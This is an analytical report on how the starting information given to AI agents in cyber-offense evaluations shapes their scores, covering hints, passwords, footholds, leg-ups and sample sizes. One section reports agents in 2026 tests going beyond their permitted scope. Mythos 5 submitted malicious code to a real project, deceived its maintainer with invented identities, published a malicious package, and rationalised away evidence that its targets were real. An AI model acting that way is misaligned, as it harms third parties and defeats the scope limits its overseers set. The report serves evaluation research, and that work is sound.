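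Guidance now has much less room to raise the best models' scores on puzzles like those in Cybench. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best unguided scores on that benchmark rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, though some of these scores cover only part of it. The largest possible gain from guidance therefore fell from 90 percentage points to 18.

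NIST looked for Cybench runs in which a model had found the flag or a walkthrough online, and identified three by GPT-5 and one by o3. That is too few to explain the rise to 82%, but it shows that agents in "unguided" runs can still get help that the evaluator didn't supply.

OpenAI has used a similar idea in its own cyber range, testing models with no help, with hints, and with partial solver code (an unfinished program for carrying out the attack). XBOW (2025), which builds an AI system for security testing, quotes the unaided result from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). GPT-5, like the earlier o3, was "unable to solve any of the cyber range scenarios unaided", including the easy ones.

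A score of zero without help has at least two possible causes. The model may be unable to think of a workable plan, or it may have one but be unable to carry it out. Testing the model again with hints and with the solver code can help identify the cause. If hints are enough for success, planning was probably the main obstacle. If the model succeeds only with the solver code, it probably also had trouble turning the plan into working commands.

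The conditions also represent different users. The unaided condition is closest to a novice who types in a goal and waits. An experienced intruder can supply the plan, as the operators of GTG-1002 apparently did to some extent, and can also write part of the code. The score with help is more relevant for such a user, and an unaided score of zero is weak evidence that skilled attackers could gain nothing from the model.

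The result for GPT-5 is more than a year old. GPT-5.5 has since completed some runs of AISI's The Last Ones, which starts the agent inside the network but doesn't give it a plan, so OpenAI's newer models may no longer need help to complete an attack with many steps. The Last Ones is a different range from OpenAI's, however, so these runs don't show how much OpenAI's hints would help GPT-5.5.

### Whether newer models still need to be told

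The table puts the comparisons of described and undescribed flaws together.

| Study | Model or agents | Flaw not described | Flaw described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | 7% | 87% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Best agent using GPT-4o | 13% | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight agents from 2025 | 0–12.5% | 32.5–67.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, web stage | GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 33.0% |
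| Liu and colleagues, network stage | GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 46.3% |

In the table, giving the model the description multiplies the success rate by about 13 for GPT-4 and by about two or less for GPT-5.5. This doesn't establish that newer models need less help, because the tasks differ, some studies count the best of several attempts and others an average, and the figures for GPT-4o are disputed. Showing such a trend would require testing old and new models on the same flaws, with and without the description.

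Even then, a smaller gap could mean either that a model is better at finding flaws or that it is worse at exploiting them. Suppose a model exploits a flaw it knows about with probability *e*, and finds the flaw without a description with probability *f*. Its success rate is *e* with the description and *f* × *e* without it, so the gap is *e* × (1 − *f*).

- A model that can't exploit anything has *e* = 0 and therefore no gap. GPT-3.5 was in this position in Fang and colleagues' experiment.
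- A model that exploits 90% of known flaws but finds only 10% of them has a gap of 81 percentage points.
- A model that exploits 90% and also finds 90% has a gap of only nine points.

As models improve, the gap may therefore grow before it shrinks. Publishing only the gap doesn't show whether a model has become good at finding flaws or was never able to exploit them. Zhang and colleagues expected a similar shift in BountyBench. In 2025, giving agents the full bug report separated strong agents from weak ones better than giving them little information, but they predicted that this would reverse once agents could exploit almost everything in the reports.

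Finding flaws may have become less of an obstacle. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says its tests suggest the model is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. Fang and colleagues concluded nearly the reverse about GPT-4. But the two claims use different standards. Fang and colleagues' agent had to exploit a flaw in a test copy of the software, while a real attack may also have to get past defences.

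Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes FrontierCyber, a test on current, widely used systems that keep their normal defences. Success rates remain low, although each success means a model has compromised a system people really use. A low rate doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from finding the flaw and how much from getting past the defences. Giving the model a description of the flaw in some runs would help to separate the two.

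CVE-Bench could have provided a direct comparison over time, since it has both settings and OpenAI has continued to use it. *CyberEvolver* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of the 40 tasks in the zero-day setting, without source code. A zero-day score can show progress at finding and exploiting flaws together, but somebody would also have to run the same model with the descriptions to tell whether the gap has narrowed.

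The gap between guided and unguided scores has therefore clearly narrowed for puzzles, where the best unguided scores are now high. A similar narrowing for real software is plausible but unproven. An evaluator who assumes in late 2026 that a model can't attack without being told the flaw would be relying mainly on GPT-4's result from 2024.

### Passwords and footholds are a different question

These experiments are good evidence that knowing the flaw or having a plan often helps an agent. They don't measure how much a password or a foothold helps, because none of them varies either one alone.

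AgentCyberRange comes closest to measuring the effect of leaked credentials, but its most detailed hints give the credentials' locations along with other weaknesses. The score's rise from 31.7% to 46.3% reflects all of this information together, so it doesn't show how much the credentials contributed.

The other benchmarks supply logins in ways that don't allow a comparison. CVE-Bench gives agents the username and password of an ordinary account for one of its eight attacks, in both the zero-day and one-day settings. BountyBench provides logins where a task needs them. In one of its systems, an agent looking for an unknown flaw gets the logins of two users, while an agent with the full report gets only one login, plus the identifier of the project to attack.

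The effect of a description on an agent's score is a poor estimate of the effect of a password. A description tells the agent what to try, but the agent still has to make the attack work. A valid password may require almost no skill to use, and it can open a system that has no known flaw. A foothold provides even more help because it also lets the agent contact machines it couldn't reach before.

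One piece of information can also substitute for another. In the invented Larkmoor example, the agent's chances were 0.8 for reconnaissance, 0.3 for access and 0.6 for the objective. Suppose that either a working password or a description of a flaw in the gateway would raise the chance of access to 0.9. Either one alone would raise overall success from 14% to 43%. Supplying both can't raise it above 48%, which is the chance of completing the other two stages. Someone who added the password second would measure a gain of less than five points and might conclude that passwords have little effect.

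To separate the effects of the password and the description, evaluators would need at least four versions of the test with the same model, budget and objective: one that gives the agent neither, one with only the password, one with only the description, and one with both. Another version that starts the agent from a foothold would show how much it gains from skipping the break-in. That version would also test the formula, because its score should match the third factor if the way an agent gets in doesn't affect what it can do afterwards.

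CISA's test of the federal agency suggests that an attacker's starting position matters, at least for people, since the red team got much further from an employee's workstation than from the Solaris servers. AISI's planned version of Zero Energy, which has one start outside the network and one inside, could provide a similar comparison for AI models. If AISI runs the same models towards the same objective from both positions, the difference in their success rates will directly measure how much starting inside helps in that range.

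## Tests whose starting information was wrong

AISI plans separate outside and inside starts for Zero Energy because agents in the first version started from a position its designers had not intended. Evaluators made other mistakes with starting information in 2026. AISI ran some tests with instructions that seemed to rule out any permitted solution, and the testing company Irregular gave an invented target a name that belonged to a real website. In both cases the agents could reach the internet, and some attacked real people or companies.

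### A router fault in Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a firm that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with help from SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The firm has three separate Windows networks, one for its offices, one for system management and one for research. According to Help Net Security, the protections include a dedicated computer for administrators' work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines.

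Some press reports confuse Zero Energy with The Last Ones. Mathur's description of the target as a "small, weakly defended company network" fits The Last Ones, which AISI built without defensive tools. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* correctly reports that the attack path in The Last Ones was complex but already known, while Zero Energy had no planted path.

AISI meant the agents to start outside the firm's network, with no Windows login, and to take over one of the firm's exposed machines before going further. But a configuration error let the range's router accept connections from the agents' machine as if they came from inside. The agents could therefore reach protected services and the servers that manage the firm's accounts without first taking over an exposed machine.

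| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

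The results are strong evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do from the starting position it was given. It succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of doing that, so the true rate in this range is probably above 78%. The model had no login, no hints and no planted path to find. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

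The comparison with the older model also still holds despite the error. The fault was in the range's router, so GPT-5.6 Sol presumably could reach the internal services too, and it still failed every time. Its failure is harder to interpret than the others' success, though, because it may never have discovered that it had this access.

Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra "broke in on the first try", but the fault made breaking in unnecessary. The test measured only one part of the three-stage formula, the chance of reaching the objective from inside, and left the chance of initial access unknown. The model's twelve successes in twelve attempts would be compatible with a 5% chance of getting past the exposed machines, which would limit its end-to-end success rate to at most 5%, or with a 95% chance, which might put that rate close to 95%.

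A test in which the model gets in through a single fault at the boundary only shows what happens in networks with the same fault. AISI wanted to know whether a model could get past a boundary without one, and it described the result as a start from assumed compromise. The fault could also be counted as a genuine weakness in the network, since intruders find and use such weaknesses. AISI took that view of an unplanned error in its own cloud platform, which it counted as a real find.

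The position doesn't match an ordinary assumed breach either. An intruder on the Larkmoor accounts clerk's computer has the clerk's account, but a firewall may separate that computer from the most important servers. The agents in Zero Energy had a route to those servers but no account. If they had taken over an exposed machine as planned, they could have reached less of the network but might have found a password on the machine. The error therefore probably made the test easier, but how much easier is uncertain.

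Other conditions also favoured the agents. The security software worked automatically, with no security team to read its alerts, and had no updates from September 2026 or later. AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards login secrets, because they didn't work well in the range's virtual machines. However, AISI thinks a larger budget, a better scaffold or a human guide could have improved the agents' results.

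AISI presents the results as a lower bound on what the models can do. This is reasonable for attacks that start inside this network, but not for breaking into it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks on their own. That judgement depends on what the NCSC knows about British companies' security as well as on the test. A company with an unpatched gateway may be easier to enter than Zero Energy was meant to be.

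### Instructions that seemed to rule out a solution

In July 2026, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. OpenAI reports that the agents had to take over three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt named the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they had to leave alone.

AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that the models' developers use to block cyberattacks. But it didn't tell the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet, or forbid them to deceive people.

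According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents then took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The attempt failed because a person recognised the code as malicious. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

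Part of the cause was that AISI had misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, so the agent wrongly believed every solution required it to go beyond the permitted scope. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), which draws on AISI's technical report, the harder range, DL-v2, sometimes ran with the instructions for DL-v1. The reader also quotes a line in which AISI told the agents not to give up if their first approach failed.

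An agent in this position has been told to persist when the permitted routes appear not to work. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and more transgressive solutions. But it cautions that the faulty prompts do not fully explain the behaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. Measuring the prompt's contribution would require comparing how often the behaviour occurs with correct and with faulty instructions. With only ten affected runs, nine of them from one model, the estimate would be rough.

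The faulty prompts also affect the capability score, in the opposite direction from the router fault. An agent that fails because its instructions describe the wrong range looks less capable than it is. According to the reader's comment, Mythos 5 did not capture the flag in any run where it took unsanctioned actions. A table of flags captured would record all nine runs as ordinary failures, even though in one of them the agent had researched a real person and built a campaign to deceive them, an ability AISI hadn't set out to test.

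Schneier, a security writer, argues from the published prompt that the models broke no rules and only found loopholes in them, as a genie does when it grants a badly worded wish. The missing rules on internet use support this reading. It is less convincing for the attack on the open-source project, because the prompt said which networks were in scope and the project was on none of them. AISI's diagram of the attack, reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), shows that the agent searched the internet for keywords related to the scenario and found a code repository that it "appeared to mistakenly believe was connected to the task". The agent was therefore mistaken about who owned the target, and a better-worded rule might not have corrected that.

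### Giving the agent the correct facts

AISI's researchers later tested whether correct information would have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. In long runs, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the scope. Another program, without internet access, simulated the results of the model's commands.

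After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of those 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues are right to find the three remaining attacks worrying. The other 22 samples matter to anyone who writes a prompt, because a plain prohibition prevented an attack when 16 pieces of evidence had not. A prohibition may have a different effect in an actual prompt, since this one was in a summary of the model's own work, where evaluators don't usually put rules about scope.

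Mythos 5 also explained away evidence. For example, it noticed that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the belief that the maintainer was simulated, and so supported carrying on. They call this motivated reasoning. If they are right, such a model may also explain away any additional background information it is given.

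In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges, each with a clearly specified, in-scope target. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside that scope.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
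| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |

These results confirm that a model can leave the permitted scope without being misinformed about the target, but they don't show that the faulty prompts in July were harmless. Every challenge began with a summary of failed earlier attempts, which may create similar pressure to a task that seems unsolvable. The rates therefore can't show how often the models would go out of scope without such a summary.

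The models' suspicions also complicate the comparison. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. The newer Anthropic models often raised the possibility that the challenge was a test of their behaviour, which may partly explain their low rates. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs, so its 60% rate is less likely to be a reaction to being tested.

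### An invented company with a real website

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized firm get into a production database. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the target firm. The company normally checks that such a name doesn't belong to an existing company or website, but this time it missed a little-known domain with that name.

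The agents received the firm's name and the internal addresses where they should find it. In a sealed range, both would have identified the same target, but this range was connected to the internet by mistake, so the name also led to a real website. Irregular says that models from several of its customers attacked that site in a small number of runs, though they were not instructed to go there. In one run, a model went on to another site with a similar name and found credentials that someone had posted publicly.

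OpenAI's account, dated 4 August, is consistent with this. Its model mistook the real site for part of the simulation, exploited a basic weakness in it, and then found and used credentials to operate it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had described the same collision on 30 July. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials from the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.

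The shared name was probably not enough to cause these attacks by itself, but it gave a stuck agent a plausible alternative target. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 turned to the real company after it had trouble reaching the simulated one. Irregular adds that such attacks usually came late, often hundreds of turns into a run. Most agents given the same company name and open connection stayed inside the simulation.

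OpenAI and Anthropic both say their models were also told, falsely, that they had no internet access. An agent that believes this has good reason to think any website it can open is part of the simulation. The false statement can explain why the attacks began, but not fully why they continued. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

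Irregular argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour, because the site was so poorly protected. This is convincing for capability, since most leading models could have exploited the site, but less so for behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models differ widely in how readily they attack outsiders, and poor security doesn't explain why a model continues after recognising that the site is real.

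### Two breaches without a shared name

Anthropic found the four Opus 4.7 runs by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Two other runs had led to breaches of two other organisations. Irregular writes that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, which fits the name collision both developers reported. But Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios, and the company's name played no part in the other two.

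In one test, Mythos 5 found misleading setup instructions for the invented company's new programmers, which told them to install a software package that did not exist. This would have been harmless in a sealed range, but the test had open internet access, and anyone could claim the package's name on the real public registry where programmers share such packages. Mythos 5 published malicious code under that name. The code was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's automatic scanner. Mythos 5 then used credentials from the scanner to get further into the security company, which it had not known existed.

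A check like the one Irregular makes on company names would not have caught this. That check finds names that someone already owns, and this package was dangerous because nobody owned its name.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It later concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it took the systems' date of 2026 as proof of a staged environment, although the date was correct. Realistic ranges contain many details that would look the same in a real network, so an agent that already expects a simulation can read almost any of them as confirmation.

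In the last case, which involved no misleading name, an internal research model couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and compromised one company's application. The prompt had described an environment without internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. The model later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the challenge, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

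Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure, and thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. That may be true of many models, but it is doubtful for Mythos 5, which tried to attack outsiders in 60% of Järviniemi and colleagues' challenges even though each one specified the permitted target. Anthropic published its view in July, before those results existed.

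## Choosing and reporting a starting point

Firms that hire human attackers to test live systems agree in writing beforehand on what the attackers may know, which systems they may touch and what help they may get. British financial regulators have required such tests under the CBEST framework since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar framework, TIBER-EU. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) reports that the ECB has adopted it for the tests that significant banks must undergo at least once every three years.

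### Who gathers the information

In both frameworks, an outside company called the threat intelligence provider studies the bank and the groups likely to target it, and a separate red team plans its attack from the provider's findings. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), these findings cover staff usernames and passwords, vulnerable software, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, employees' posts on social media, and information for sale on the dark web. The ECB suggests four to six weeks for the provider's work and requires at least 12 weeks for the attack.

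A real attacker may prepare for months and can break the law to learn about the bank's internal network. To make up for this, the bank may give the testers extra information, such as a technical overview of the systems in scope. The ECB calls this a grey-box test, as opposed to a black-box test, in which the testers get no extra information. The information must be something an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and without legal or ethical limits.

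AI evaluators could adopt this rule, but it allows a lot of information. An attacker with unlimited time and no scruples could learn almost anything about Larkmoor, including the name of the server with the drawings, and the rule doesn't account for how many attackers would go to that trouble. This matters less to a bank, which wants to find its weaknesses. The ECB says that banks learn more from a test when they give the testers more relevant information. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's ability has to be stricter about what to tell it.

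The separation of roles may be more useful to copy. Larkmoor's evaluators built the range and know where the drawings are, so they could easily write a hint that reveals more than they intend. A colleague who has seen only the simulated public pages could write the agent's briefing instead.

CBEST also requires the intelligence provider to immediately report any serious weakness it finds before the attack, and the bank may fix it. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* then allows the red team to simulate the weakness during the test, so that reporting it doesn't put the team at a disadvantage. CISA's red team had no such protection, and it lost much of its access when it reported the web shell at the infrastructure company.

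### Leg-ups

A leg-up is help that lets a red team continue past a step it has not completed. It may be a login, a connection to the internal network, a device, or information about a system. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) allows one when the team can't advance on its own and has no reasonable alternative. The team may be stuck because it has run out of time, doesn't know enough about the business, or has met a good defence. The control team (a small group of bank staff who know about the test) and the supervising authority's test manager must both approve the leg-up.

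Before it attacks, the red team writes a plan that states what each leg-up includes, who will provide it, by what deadline and through what procedure. The control team can then prepare an account, for example, without alerting the colleagues whose response it is testing. The ECB rules out leg-ups that hand over the final objective or switch off security controls. In its report after the test, the red team lists the leg-ups it received, the objectives it missed and the attack paths that failed. The bank includes the leg-ups in its own summary of the test.

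CBEST calls the same practice "de-chaining". The regulator has to agree to it, and the testers note it in their report. They also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources.

The security firm mnemonic argues in *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* that TIBER-EU is often unclear about when and how to use leg-ups. The ECB's guidance does specify when to use them, but it lets the control team decide what kind of help to give. The firm recommends using the smallest leg-up that is sufficient.

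Under the ECB's rules, the authority issues a certificate at the end of the test, which other authorities may use to recognise the test. The certificate must state the dates, the scope and the length of the attack, but the ECB's list of required contents doesn't mention leg-ups. Someone who sees only the certificate therefore can't tell whether the bank gave the red team its way in, and the headline result of an AI evaluation can likewise omit whether the model was given access.

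Evaluators could use leg-ups to learn about the later stages of an attack from runs that would otherwise end early. Suppose an agent starts outside Larkmoor with only the goal, and the evaluators give it the clerk's login if it hasn't broken in after using half its tokens. In 40 runs, the agent breaks in unaided ten times and copies the drawings in six of those runs. It receives the login in the other 30 runs and copies the drawings in 18 of them.

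The end-to-end result is 6 of 40, or 15%. Adding the 18 would give 24 of 40, or 60%, and would credit the agent with 18 break-ins it never made. The 18 of 30 is also not equivalent to a result from a fresh inside start, because these agents have only half their tokens left and may be distracted by a long record of failed attempts. The evaluators should therefore report the two groups separately.

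AISI has used a less formal version of this method. Ghanem described sessions in which a person gives an agent hints between its actions to find out how close the agent is to solving a task. He presented the results as qualitative. If the evaluators chose the hints in advance and logged each one they gave, they could also measure how much help each model needed.

### A reconnaissance package for every team

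Organisers of a short exercise can also supply reconnaissance to everyone at the start. The CISS 2025 finals, a contest in attacking industrial systems at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), gave each of ten teams a four-hour session on working installations for water treatment, water distribution and electricity. SUTD's *Finals Briefing* (2025) sets out what the organisers planned to provide beforehand:

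- a dataset by 3 September, with recordings of network traffic and the plants' stored operating data
- the list of attack objectives on 9 September
- a three-hour session between 16 and 24 September in which teams could explore the systems but not attack them.

Four hours would leave little time to learn how an unfamiliar water plant works. In the same briefing, the security specialist Marina Krotofil explained that ordinary scanning tools reveal little about industrial devices, so network diagrams and engineering drawings are essential. Giving every team the same material also makes their results easier to compare.

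However, the package represents an unusually well-informed intruder. Someone who has recordings of a plant's internal traffic has probably already been inside its network, or knows somebody who has. A contest that begins this way can measure how well teams use reconnaissance, but not whether they could have gathered it.

Krotofil also advised the teams to assume that documentation is incomplete or partly wrong. Evaluators could include similar gaps and errors in the starting information they give an agent. If Larkmoor's network map omits one server and shows another that the firm has retired, the agent has to check the map before relying on it.

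### Matching the start to the claim

The best starting point depends on the claim the result is meant to support. An evaluator should decide on that claim first and then give the agent what the attacker it describes would have.

| Claim about the model | Suitable start | What would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It can do this once it is in a network | Inside, from a foothold that the report describes | A foothold that few intruders get |
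| It can attack a company if someone gives it only a goal | Outside, with no login or hints | A list of the company's systems, or a leg-up |
| It can exploit leaked passwords | Outside, with working and dead passwords mixed together | One password that the evaluators have checked |
| It could help a dishonest employee | That employee's usual account and computer | Permissions that the job doesn't include |
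| It makes a skilled attacker more dangerous | The plan and tools such an attacker would have | No comparison with the same attacker working without the model |

In CBEST's procedure for simulating a dishonest employee, the testers and the bank agree on the insider's account permissions and knowledge of the business, and they consider using a real user profile and a live device. According to the Bank of England, such scenarios let a bank test the controls inside its network, where defences may be weaker than at the edge.

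The claim about starting from a goal alone matters in practice because OpenAI's safety rules use similar words. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, gives two ways for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real, critical systems and write working attacks on them, without human help. The other is to invent and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI said at the same time that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the threshold.

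Only a start outside the target, with no login and no hints, fully meets the second condition. An agent that starts on the clerk's computer has been given access as well as a goal. Zero Energy would have come close to meeting the condition if the router fault hadn't let its agents skip the break-in.

A model that fails a goal-only test could still be Critical. It might meet the first condition, which doesn't require attacking a whole company. It might also have failed because a closed range had no leaked passwords for sale and no employees to deceive. Success is also limited evidence, since one range can't represent all hardened targets and the August announcement doesn't define "hardened".

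### Recording what each step presupposes

An attack tree helps an evaluator see what a starting point removes from a test. The tree has the objective at the top and branches for the ways of reaching it. Irregular builds the scenarios in CyScenarioBench from such trees. Its researchers study a real incident, arrange the attackers' decisions and constraints as a tree, and build a new environment around it. They label each step with the skills it requires and the conditions that must hold before an attacker can take it.

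Larkmoor's evaluators could write the conditions for one branch as a table and mark which of them the starting information already meets.

| Step | What the step presupposes | Start with a leaked password | Start with an inside login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in at the gateway | The gateway's address, a working password and no second factor | Evaluators supply the password; the agent finds the gateway | Not needed |
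| Explore the office network | A connection and an employee's account | The agent gains both at the gateway | Evaluators supply both |
| Cross the second firewall | A machine or account that the engineering network accepts | The agent must find one | The agent must find one |
| Copy the drawings | Permission to open the folder | The agent must gain it | The agent must gain it |

The table also makes mistakes easier to spot. If the clerk's password fails because her account requires a second factor, the evaluators will see that they didn't meet a condition in the first row. They could also add a row for a flaw in the gateway that would let an agent get in without a password.

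Irregular uses its trees at three levels. A task tests one skill, a path tests a sequence of steps along one branch, and a campaign simulates the full attack with several possible routes. A path can start in the middle of the tree, so its score depends on conditions that the evaluators have met for the agent. Red-team plans under TIBER-EU and CBEST have to list similar conditions as prerequisites for the planned attacks.

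A tree includes only the routes that somebody thought of. A tree drawn from the design of Zero Energy would not have shown that its router accepted outside connections as internal ones. Evaluators can find such errors by scanning the range from the agent's machine before the first run and comparing what they can reach with the conditions in the tree. Irregular keeps its scenarios private so that models can't learn them, but this also stops outsiders from checking the trees. Irregular could publish the conditions that each scenario supplies without revealing how to solve it.

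### Two positions, with and without a password

The four-version design that separates the effect of a password from that of a flaw's description can also separate the effect of a password from that of a starting position. The invented success rates below are for one model attacking Larkmoor.

| Position | No credential | Clerk's working password |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | 10% | 40% |
| Office network | 40% | 60% |

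The password adds 30 percentage points for an agent outside and 20 for one inside. Moving the agent inside adds 30 points if it has no password and 20 if it has one. An evaluator who tested only an outside agent without the password and an inside agent with it would find a gain of 50 points but couldn't divide it between the password and the position.

Starting an agent in the office network without a login has a real counterpart in TIBER-EU, which lets red teams enter a building and plant a device on the network if the bank formally consents. AISI's planned two-start version of Zero Energy would fill one column of this table if neither start includes a login.

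The four versions need the same range, objective, model, scaffold and token budget, and the same instructions apart from the sentences that describe the starting point. The evaluators should also mix the order of the runs, so that a temporary fault in the range doesn't affect only one version.

Even with equal budgets, agents that start outside have fewer tokens left once they break in than agents that start inside. This is realistic for a user with a fixed amount to spend, but it means that agents starting inside do better partly because they have more tokens left. Evaluators can separate this effect from the benefit of the access itself by recording how many tokens each agent has left when it gets in. The right-hand column assumes a working password, so the success rate with a leaked password that may no longer work lies between the two columns.

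### How many runs are enough

Small numbers of runs make all these comparisons uncertain. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson interval is a version that works well for small samples. If a share *p* of *n* runs succeeds, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

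For 3 successes in 10 runs, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or 11% to 60%. When every run fails, the simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives an interval of 0% to 0%, as if failure were certain. The Wilson interval for no successes in 10 runs is 0% to 28%.

| Runs from each start | Interval if 30% succeed | Interval if 60% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11–60% | 31–83% |
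| 40 | 18–45% | 45–74% |
| 100 | 22–40% | 50–69% |

The two versions of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 runs, so their results have the wide intervals in the top row. If Larkmoor's evaluators saw 3 of 10 runs succeed from outside and 6 of 10 from inside, they couldn't be confident that starting inside had helped.

Two success rates can differ even if their intervals overlap slightly. With 40 runs from each start, the two intervals meet at about 45%, but a direct test of the difference would give strong evidence that it is real. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, evaluators need about 42 runs from each start to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

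That comes to 168 runs for all four versions. They would cost about $14,000 in total at the $85 that AISI paid for a full run with Claude Opus 4.6, or about $72,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median cost in Zero Energy. A government institute or large AI company could afford either, but runs that take more than 40 hours also require many copies of the range working in parallel.

Finding out whether a password helps less from inside than from outside takes far more runs. In the invented example, the gains differ by only ten points, and measuring that difference with a margin of error of ten points would take about 1,300 runs. Most evaluators would do better to choose the two starting points that matter most for their claim and run each often enough.

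### What more realistic information costs

Passwords that no longer work are among the easiest things to add to a range. As the example of 500 leaked pairs showed, they make a test harder only if wrong guesses have consequences, so evaluators also need to set up account lockouts or an alarm for failed logins. They should decide whether every run uses the same list. A fixed list makes models easier to compare, while a new list for each run prevents one lucky arrangement from affecting the whole result.

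Evaluators can also add irrelevant documents easily, because a language model can write thousands of them. If Larkmoor's shared drive held 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, an agent that read them all once would use a fifth of AISI's usual budget of 100 million tokens. An agent that searched by keyword would avoid most of that reading, and the test should reward this skill. The evaluators still have to check the documents, since generated text may contradict the real clues or differ so much in style that the important file stands out.

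Making the clues on different machines fit together takes more skilled work. Ghanem explained that programs can generate a range by combining ready-made weaknesses, but that this makes it hard to design a coherent story. His example was a PDF in one part of a network that reveals how another part works. Such a clue is useful only if somebody has planned the whole network. Ghanem suspected that good ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. The extra work is hard to justify for a test of one exploit, but a test of reconnaissance has little value without such clues.

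Simulated people are harder still. Irregular simulates employees who respond to attempts to deceive them and whose caution varies with their role. In some of its scenarios, the model must also extract a login from recordings of meetings. These additions test abilities that most of the ranges described earlier leave out, but they also make the score depend on how gullible the simulated employees are. Irregular says that the employees' decisions reflect human behaviour observed in security research, though its working draft gives no figures comparing them with real staff. Irregular also acknowledges that a simulation can't fully reproduce the human side of a real organisation.

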